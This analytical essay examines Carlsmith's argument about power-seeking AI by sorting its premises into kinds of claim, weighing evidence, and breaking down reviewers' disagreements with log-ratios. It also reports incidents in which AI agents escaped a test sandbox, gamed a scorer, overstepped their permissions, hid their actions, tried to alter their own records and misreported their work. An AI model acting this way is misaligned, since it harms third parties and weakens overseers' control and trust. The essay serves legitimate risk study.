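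Garfinkel largely agreed with the chapter and said the chimpanzee analogy had helped to change his mind a little. He wrote that the reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than anything else in the report. These reasons are mainly about people, so a reader can accept them all and still think misaligned systems will be rare.

### High-Impact Failures

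For High-Impact Failures to be true, someone must deploy misaligned APS systems, the systems must receive inputs that trigger misaligned power-seeking, they must then seek power, and the total damage must exceed about $1 trillion. Each step depends on the one before, so multiplying their probabilities makes sense here.

Carlsmith gives the whole premise 65% and does not split the figure. The following numbers are illustrative, chosen only to match his total:

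0.9 (deployed) × 0.8 (seeks power on the inputs it meets) × 0.9 (damage large enough) ≈ 0.65

Suppose governments introduce strict licensing and the chance of deployment halves to 0.45. The product falls to about 0.32, even though no AI system's objectives have changed. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, his overall estimate falls from about 5% to about 2.6%. Halving the middle factor would have the same effect, so someone who reports only a 32% probability for the premise has not told us whether their confidence is in the regulators or in the AI systems.

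The first factor is the chance that *anyone* deploys such a system. Suppose 20 developers decide independently, and each has an 11% chance of deploying it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 0.90. Halving each developer's chance to 5.5% only lowers the overall chance to about 0.68. Each developer's chance would have to fall to about 3% to bring the overall chance down to about 0.45. A modest improvement in everyone's caution may therefore reduce the overall chance less than a rule that reduces the number of developers.

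Deployment is mostly a human decision, but Carlsmith also considers "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence without anyone releasing it. Whether this happens depends on the system's disposition and ability to escape, and on the developer's decision about how well to guard it.

The middle factor combines the system's disposition, which is how it responds to a given input, with the inputs it receives. Those inputs depend on how people use the system and on events outside their control, such as a war or a market crash. If a firm uses its system only for a narrow task in familiar conditions, the system may never receive the inputs that would trigger power-seeking.

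The damage depends on what the systems can do and how well people limit the harm. For comparison with the trillion-dollar threshold, Carlsmith cites estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. The threshold applies to combined damage, so many smaller failures could add up to it.

Garfinkel found the threshold hard to use because a trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a leaked virus or a policy that slows economic growth, and these would require quite different kinds of misalignment. He would rather have estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might build a thriving economy of their own and outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", so High-Impact Failures could be false even though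 people lost power. He treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound partly because it leaves out this route to disempowerment.

### Disempowerment

The disempowerment premise is about a struggle between AI systems and the people trying to stop them. Sometimes people will win easily, for example when a laboratory notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to stop.

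An AI system's capability matters only relative to that of its opponents. An AI hacker may be far better than any human hacker and still fail against defences that other AI systems have helped to build. Similarly, a system that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform large organisations that have the best technology. Some kinds of power also take time and equipment. A factory for computer chips costs billions of dollars, and scientific experiments need laboratories. A system could gain these kinds of power more easily if people had already automated their factories and laboratories, so earlier human decisions affect what it can do.

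The premise also includes a disposition claim about how far the systems would go. Thorstad distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing it until humanity has none. Carlsmith allows that a system might still seek power by other means after developers remove its tendency to harm people directly. It also matters whether the systems would cooperate against humans or compete among themselves, though humanity could lose power in either case. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees have little power over their own future even though no single human or institution rules the world.

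On the human side, people may correct the problem after the first serious failures. Companies could recall products, and governments could pass laws or agree on bans. Carlsmith points out that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. But he gives several reasons why early warnings might not be enough.

People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If trainers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so they may misbehave less often, and people could wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem because so many people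 have reasons to keep emitting.

Failure to correct a system can therefore mean that people can't stop it or that they won't, and a phrase such as "humanity fails to respond" can hide the difference. If the only way to remove every copy of a system were to shut down the internet, a government might choose not to because of the harm a shutdown would do, and the failure would then be due to a human decision. If the copies would survive even a shutdown, the failure would be due to the system's capability, since no decision would help.

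Garfinkel was also unsure what would count as disempowerment. He could picture humans dying out or living under an AI government that persecutes them, but found the less dramatic cases unclear. Carlsmith replied that he gave most weight to two scenarios. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in many different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He was more hopeful about slower versions, because people would have more time to notice and respond. Readers may therefore expect more or less from human correction depending on which scenario they have in mind.

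### Catastrophe

The catastrophe premise is mainly a value claim, because two people could agree on everything humans and AI systems will ever do and still disagree about how good the resulting future is.

Judging how bad the future would be also requires some idea of what AI systems would do with their power, which is a factual question that depends on their dispositions. Some people hope that all sufficiently intelligent systems would come to share good objectives because those objectives are right. Carlsmith rejects this reason. He argues that if someone programs an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. He finds other reasons for convergence harder to assess, such as the possibility that intelligent agents would learn to cooperate.

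Garfinkel suggested that competition might push AI systems towards the same traits whether or not anyone solves alignment. If so, losing control of them would make less difference to the long-term future. He also described an AI system like a benign dictator that cares about human welfare and equality but will not let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith was inclined to say that living under such a system would not be the relevant kind of disempowerment if people could still direct plenty of resources as they wished.

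The comparison also depends on what people would have done if they had kept control. Garfinkel raised the possibility that humans would enslave AI systems or create many that suffer, in which case losing power by accident might be morally better than keeping it. This adds a human decision claim to a premise that seems to be about AI systems.

"Existential catastrophe" is also hard to define. If we judge humanity's prospects by the best future still open to it, a permanent tyranny might not count as a catastrophe, because the tyrants could still choose a very good future, however unlikely they are to do so. If we judge by the future's expected value, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves this unresolved and invites readers to use their own definition. A reader who changes the definition may therefore change their answer without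 learning anything new about AI systems or people.

### The components of the five premises

For each component, the last column of the table describes a situation that would make it false. Every row assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the rows for the first five premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Component | Kind | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People know how to build an APS system. | Capability | No available technique can produce one. |
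| Timelines | Somebody could afford to build one. | Capability (of the engineers, at a price) | The cost exceeds what any firm or state could pay. |
| Timelines | People keep the necessary research going. | Human decision | A lasting ban or loss of funding stops it in time. |
| Alignment Difficulty | Ordinary training often produces objectives that lead to misaligned power-seeking. | Disposition | Ordinary training reliably produces systems that reject such plans. |
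| Alignment Difficulty | People would let systems receive inputs that trigger the problem. | Human decision | Operators keep every system to inputs on which it behaves well. |
| Alignment Difficulty | Safe methods cost much more than careless ones. | Capability (of the engineers) | Safe methods are about as quick and cheap, and the systems are as useful. |
| Alignment Difficulty | Flawed systems look attractive to deploy. | Human decision | Developers and buyers reject every system whose safety is in doubt. |
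| High-Impact Failures | Someone deploys misaligned APS systems. | Human decision | Developers keep all such systems in the laboratory, and none escapes. |
| High-Impact Failures | The systems meet inputs that could trigger power-seeking. | Human decision, plus outside events | Neither their users nor events present them with such inputs. |
| High-Impact Failures | They seek power on those inputs. | Disposition | They meet the inputs and do not seek power. |
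| High-Impact Failures | They are able to cause over $1 trillion of damage. | Capability | Even unopposed, they could not cause that much. |
| High-Impact Failures | People do not limit the damage in time. | Human decision | Operators or governments step in while the total is still smaller. |
| Disempowerment | AI systems can overcome human opposition. | Capability | Human defences hold against the strongest systems. |
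| Disempowerment | The systems seek power until people have almost none. | Disposition | They stop at limited power or give it back. |
| Disempowerment | People do not take the steps that would stop them. | Human decision | Governments and firms pay the cost of correction in time. |
| Catastrophe | AI systems would use their power in ways that shape the future very differently. | Disposition | They would create much the same future that people would have chosen. |
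| Catastrophe | People would have used their power well. | Human decision | People would have made a future as bad or worse. |
| Catastrophe | The loss in value is drastic. | Value | No observation alone; a better account of what makes a future good could overturn it. |

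## Matching evidence to each kind of claim

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the observation should move us:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the owner of the small firm thinks there is a 50% chance that his bookkeeper would steal, or odds of 1 to 1. He learns that the bookkeeper once passed a hard accountancy exam. If honest and dishonest bookkeepers pass equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Then some petty cash goes missing. The owner estimates that this would happen in 60% of firms with a dishonest bookkeeper and in 20% of firms with an honest one, where someone else took it. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to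 75%.

The exam is still evidence that the bookkeeper could disguise a theft, which is a capability claim. The same fact can have a high likelihood ratio for one kind of claim and a ratio of 1 for another.

### Evidence about capability

The best evidence that a system can do something is that it has done it under conditions that rule out luck and cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

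A rise of this size would be surprising if models were not getting better at long tasks, so it is good evidence for the capability part of Timelines. It is weaker evidence that a system could outperform the best humans at persuasion or military strategy. A model with a five-hour horizon also still fails half of five-hour tasks.

Capability tests can make a system look weaker than it is. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In its August 2026 technical report on a break-in at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. A model that solved all the others would score only 78%. A model that refuses to attack anything also looks incapable, so OpenAI switches off some of its safeguards during such tests.

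Cheating has the opposite effect. During the ExploitGym runs that led to the break-in, AI agents found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply hand these answers in, because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. As they understood it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing them in (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Those scores would have shown that the agents were resourceful, but not that they had the skill the test was meant to measure.

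### Evidence about disposition

Evidence about disposition has to come from situations where a system can either misbehave or refrain. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model simulated cybersecurity work and recorded whether it attacked targets without permission. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

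These results are evidence of a disposition to overstep instructions, but the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% is harder to interpret, because completing an attack requires both attempting it and succeeding. Suppose both models attempted attacks in 40% of runs. If Sol succeeded in about a sixth of its attempts and Astra in about three-quarters, their completion rates would roughly match AISI's findings even though the models were equally willing to attack. The rate of attempts would be better evidence of disposition than the rate of completed attacks.

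AISI also warned that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation, which could bias the result either way. A model might attack more freely because it believes nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it believes somebody is watching.

A model's ability to recognise a safety test matters most when the model passes. Suppose 95% of well-behaved models pass, and we initially think a particular model has a 50% chance of being well behaved. If badly behaved models can't recognise the test and only 30% of them pass, a pass raises our estimate to 76%. If they can recognise it and 90% of them pass, a pass raises our estimate to only 51%.

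OpenAI's report describes another experiment, which the company designed after the break-in to measure how often a model compromised computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's Codex coding product. A description of a model's disposition therefore has to include the circumstances it responds to. Testing a bare research model may exaggerate the danger from the product customers use. But the product's good behaviour is weak evidence of what happens inside the laboratory, where researchers often run models without those protections.

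Many older experiments used much simpler systems. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. He accepts that such failures happen, but argues that no known example comes close to the misalignment needed for catastrophe. He expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes.

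Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence against the old worry that a machine would take such an instruction literally because it understood nothing else, but poor evidence about what the model would do with real power. A model with bad motives and a good grasp of morality would give the same answer. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

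#### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to establish the disposition to seek power mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their model has an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is:

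Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. E is the average over the reward functions we think the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has more power, in this sense, when an agent starting there can expect to get more of whatever it turns out to want.

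Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. Here "tends to" means that, when the rewards are shuffled among the states in different ways, each claim holds in at least as many cases as its reverse.

For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut itself down for ever, which is one state, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. The 3 falls on shutdown in two of them and on a state in the room in the other four. The agent therefore does best by avoiding shutdown under two-thirds of these reward functions, because the room contains more states.

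Thorstad's first objection is that this does not show that agents would pursue power to the catastrophic degree the argument needs. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In their sense, an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

He also shows that a trivial change reverses the prediction. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a region the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four connected states and the room still has two, the highest of six different rewards falls in Dreamland two-thirds of the time. If most agents would now go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states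 does not predict its behaviour, and the original argument fails too.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show which values it could easily have had. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes gives a robber's preferences, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. An agent acts on the values it has, and its training makes some values much more likely than others.

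Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the systems' designers, and so show at most that designers need to use some judgement. He also objects that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

The theorems would be true whether real AI systems turned out harmless or dangerous, so on their own they are not evidence for or against the claim that real systems will seek power (their likelihood ratio is 1). They matter only when combined with an assumption about how training selects objectives. If training selected objectives almost at random, their counting argument would be alarming. We need experiments to find out how far training departs from random selection, because neither the theorems nor Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing settles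 that.

### Evidence about human decisions

People's actions are better evidence of their choices than their statements, particularly when they give something up by acting. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September 2026 in calling for slower AI development. Executives who intended to slow down would make such a call, but so might executives who only hoped that their rivals would slow down.

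A pause is harder to explain away, because a firm that cared little about safety would be less likely to delay its own products. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay offline during training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

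A written safety policy is stronger evidence of what a company will do than a spoken promise, but weaker than the company's actions, because the policy is a public commitment that the company can rewrite. Laws are harder to escape, but passing one is a choice by legislators, and we need to know when it takes effect and whether anyone enforces it.

Evidence about one developer can mislead when the claim is about all of them. For example, we can't infer much about how a less careful rival would act from a cautious decision by OpenAI. A company that releases a misaligned model because its tests missed the problem might still hold one back after a clear warning.

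### Common misfilings

Benchmark gains provide little evidence about a model's goals, although people sometimes use them that way. A model's time horizon could grow from one hour to five whether the model was loyal or treacherous, so the gain has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the model is treacherous. The gain does make this disposition claim matter more, because a more capable system could do more harm if it were treacherous.

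Revenue invites a similar mistake. Anthropic's sales show that customers want its agents, not that the agents want anything.

People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it deceives users, and decides not to release it. The test result is evidence about the model's disposition, and the decision is evidence about the company. Someone who has already counted the test result should not treat the decision as further evidence that the model is dangerous, unless the company also knew something it has not published.

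"The AI escaped" also needs sorting, because it might mean that the system was skilful, that it was determined to get out, or that somebody had left it a way out. All three were true of the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Sorting the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents taking OpenAI's ExploitGym test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

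#### What the agents could do

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level control of one connected group of machines.

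These facts are strong evidence of capability, because it is hard to see how agents without considerable hacking skill could have done this. Wijk and colleagues also believe the group of agents reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This did not take an unusually large model, since the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

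The agents also had clear limits. They were wrong about how OpenAI scored the test, and their teamwork sometimes broke down into conflict. They tried to alter records of their earlier actions, but investigators found no evidence that they succeeded. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, so we can't tell how they would have fared against a determined response at the height of the attack. However, agents were still gaining access in OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

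#### What they appeared to be after

The investigators had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI systems classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60%. About 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Agents with either motive wanted to pass a test. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on stolen solutions, while the investigators give more weight to the scorer because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

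Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details. This looks like small-scale instrumental convergence. It supports Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue such things, but offers little support for the catastrophic version. One of the most influential agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test.

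Some agents also volunteered to run experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help the others. An agent with a strong drive to preserve itself would have been less likely to do so.

The agents' attitude to rules is more troubling. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in anyway. One refused outright, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity elsewhere, but none did so.

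Thorstad's 2024 paper cites the ability of language models to reproduce human moral judgements as a reason for optimism, though it treats moral motivation as a separate question. The behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face weakens this reason, because they evidently had enough moral understanding to see the problem, but it rarely changed what they did.

The agents worked hard to disguise their actions, mostly to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. That counts somewhat against Carlsmith's fear of systems that scheme against their overseers, but the search could easily have missed subtle deception. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them about the agents, which included copies of itself.

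Some of the behaviour may also have a less sinister explanation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official collaboration tool, so agents that found messages from other agents may have treated them as legitimate requests. If so, the disposition at fault was partly a tendency to cooperate too readily.

#### What people had set up and did afterwards

OpenAI's decisions created the conditions for the attack. The company gave some agents far more room to reason than its public products allow, ran the test without its usual safeguards, and included tasks that may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the situation people had put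 them in.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the break-in and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common as training went on. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The review is evidence about where the disposition came from, which, according to The Decoder, is one of the questions METR wants independent investigators to pursue after such incidents.

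People also missed chances to stop the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice the signs and to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, so the failure came partly from what they believed.

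OpenAI later responded much more firmly. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that claim in hindsight, but the faster response to the September training incident gives it some support.

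The most important fact for Carlsmith's argument may be that nobody had released the research model, which makes the incident a real case of what he calls unintentional deployment. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, so it may also count as one of his warning shots. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and feared it might be the last.

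### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but called off the release in September. Rai reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it could also continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools when this was unsafe, but it was less likely to give up before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits.

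The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release when its tests reveal serious faults. It is weaker evidence that the company would make sacrifices for other people's safety. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so a firm that cared only about profit might have held the model back too. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider, two months after Hugging Face. The company is still refining the underlying model, so the decision may only delay the release.

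The hardest cases are the ones Carlsmith worries about, flawed systems that still look good enough to deploy. GPT-6.1 Astra did not look good enough, but GPT-6 Astra did, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI also rates GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find new weaknesses and develop attacks without step-by-step human help. In AISI's tests, which left out OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs.

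Anthropic's decision supports the opposite conclusion. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

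Dropping a promise to pause is different from refusing to pause, and Anthropic has delayed training a model over security concerns. But a company is much more likely to withdraw the promise if it foresees situations in which it would carry on with inadequate safeguards, since otherwise it would have little reason to. The exception for close competition also matches Carlsmith's prediction that a race would make careful developers less careful.

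OpenAI's decision is the better evidence about whether developers reject systems with visible faults, because the company gave up a launch. Anthropic's revision should count for more in judging whether somebody will eventually deploy a dangerous system, because it applies to future cases in which safety and competition conflict, whereas OpenAI's decision concerned one unreliable product at a time of intense scrutiny. The evidence of restraint would be stronger if a developer withheld a profitable model with no visible faults, because it could not rule out hidden ones, while a rival was about to release its own.

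## Measuring reviewers' disagreement premise by premise

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 2%, but they disagreed about every premise they both answered. The philosopher David Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by then, but he gave High-Impact Failures 95% if the earlier premises held. The other reviewer, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

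### The published probabilities

Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews. Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that form.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reported their medians, which appear in the last row below. The "Product" column shows the product of the six figures in each row. The "Stated" column shows the overall probability each reviewer gave, which did not have to equal the product.

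| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
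| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
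| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | under 0.001% |
| Superforecasters (May 2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.21% | 1% |

Three rows are incomplete. Nate Soares skipped Incentives and gave one figure for everything after Alignment Difficulty, so his answers can't be compared with the others' premise by premise. Wallace gave no probability for Catastrophe. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave none for Alignment Difficulty and only upper or lower bounds for most of the rest. Carlsmith suspected the reviewer had misread the Catastrophe premise and could not tell whether the Timelines answer meant over 99% or over 0.99%. That leaves nine reviewers with six usable answers each.

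### Splitting a gap with log-ratios

Garfinkel's total is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's. Each total is a product of probabilities, so the ratio between their estimates for a premise shows how much it contributes to the gap better than the difference in percentage points does. Garfinkel is 35 points lower on Timelines and only 25 points lower on Alignment Difficulty, but Alignment Difficulty lowers his total more. Going from 65% to 30% on Timelines divides the product by 2.17, while going from 40% to 15% on Alignment Difficulty divides it by 2.67.

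Because the premises multiply, the ratios between two people's answers multiply as well. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so each premise gets a definite share of the gap:

log(Carlsmith's total ÷ Garfinkel's total) = the sum, over the six premises, of log(Carlsmith's answer ÷ Garfinkel's answer)

The shares are the same whatever the base of the logarithm. In base 2, a log-ratio is 1 if Garfinkel's answer is half of Carlsmith's, 2 if it is a quarter, and negative if it is higher.

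| Premise | Carlsmith ÷ Garfinkel | Log-ratio (halvings) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65 ÷ 30 = 2.17 | 1.12 | 30% |
| Incentives | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40 ÷ 15 = 2.67 | 1.42 | 39% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65 ÷ 50 = 1.30 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40 ÷ 30 = 1.33 | 0.42 | 11% |
| Catastrophe | 95 ÷ 75 = 1.27 | 0.34 | 9% |
| All six | 12.7 | 3.67 | 100% |

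(The figures are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

About 39% of the gap comes from Alignment Difficulty, 30% from Timelines and none from Incentives. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's figure for Alignment Difficulty and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 0.4% to about 1.1%. We can't tell from the calculation why he put Alignment Difficulty at 15%. He might expect ordinary training to produce harmless objectives, safe methods to be cheap, or buyers to be strict.

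Leopold Aschenbrenner's total is almost the same as Garfinkel's, but he agrees with Carlsmith exactly on Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Timelines accounts for 42% of his gap with Carlsmith, Disempowerment for 30% and Catastrophe for 28%. Persuading him that alignment is as hard as Carlsmith believes would not narrow the gap, since both already give that premise 40%.

The method also works for reviewers whose estimates are higher than Carlsmith's. Lifland's total is about six times Carlsmith's, with Disempowerment accounting for 39% of the difference and Alignment Difficulty for 36%. For Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44%, the same two premises account for 40% and 29%. Timelines accounts for none of the difference for Lifland and only 8% for Kokotajlo.

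Differences can also cancel out. Neel Nanda gives Incentives 50% where Carlsmith gives 80%, and Disempowerment 64% where Carlsmith gives 40%. These two differences cancel exactly, so Alignment Difficulty accounts for practically all of the remaining gap. A reader who looked only at the shares might miss that the two men disagree substantially about all three premises.

A premise's share of the gap can exceed 100%. Anonymous 1's low figure for High-Impact Failures would, on its own, make the total 6.5 times lower than Carlsmith's. But this reviewer is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Timelines, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, so the total is only 2.3 times lower. High-Impact Failures therefore accounts for 229% of the gap. In cases like this, the separate log-ratios are more informative than the shares.

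### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

The superforecasters first answered on their own. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their judgments. The May 2023 medians use each forecaster's last forecast.

The superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. They are much less worried than he is about the last three. If the first three are true, their medians imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with 25% from his figures.

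Disempowerment contributes 3.0 halvings to the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters', High-Impact Failures 1.4 and Catastrophe 1.2. The first three premises together reduce the gap by 1.0, leaving 4.6 halvings. Disempowerment contributes the most because the superforecasters' 5% is an eighth of Carlsmith's 40%.

That calculation explains the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the product of the superforecasters' medians, which is 0.2%. Their stated overall probability is 1%, nearly five times the product. The median forecaster on one premise need not be the median forecaster on the next, so the product of the medians need not equal the median overall estimate. The premise medians show where the group differs from Carlsmith, but multiplying them exaggerates the gap between the two overall estimates.

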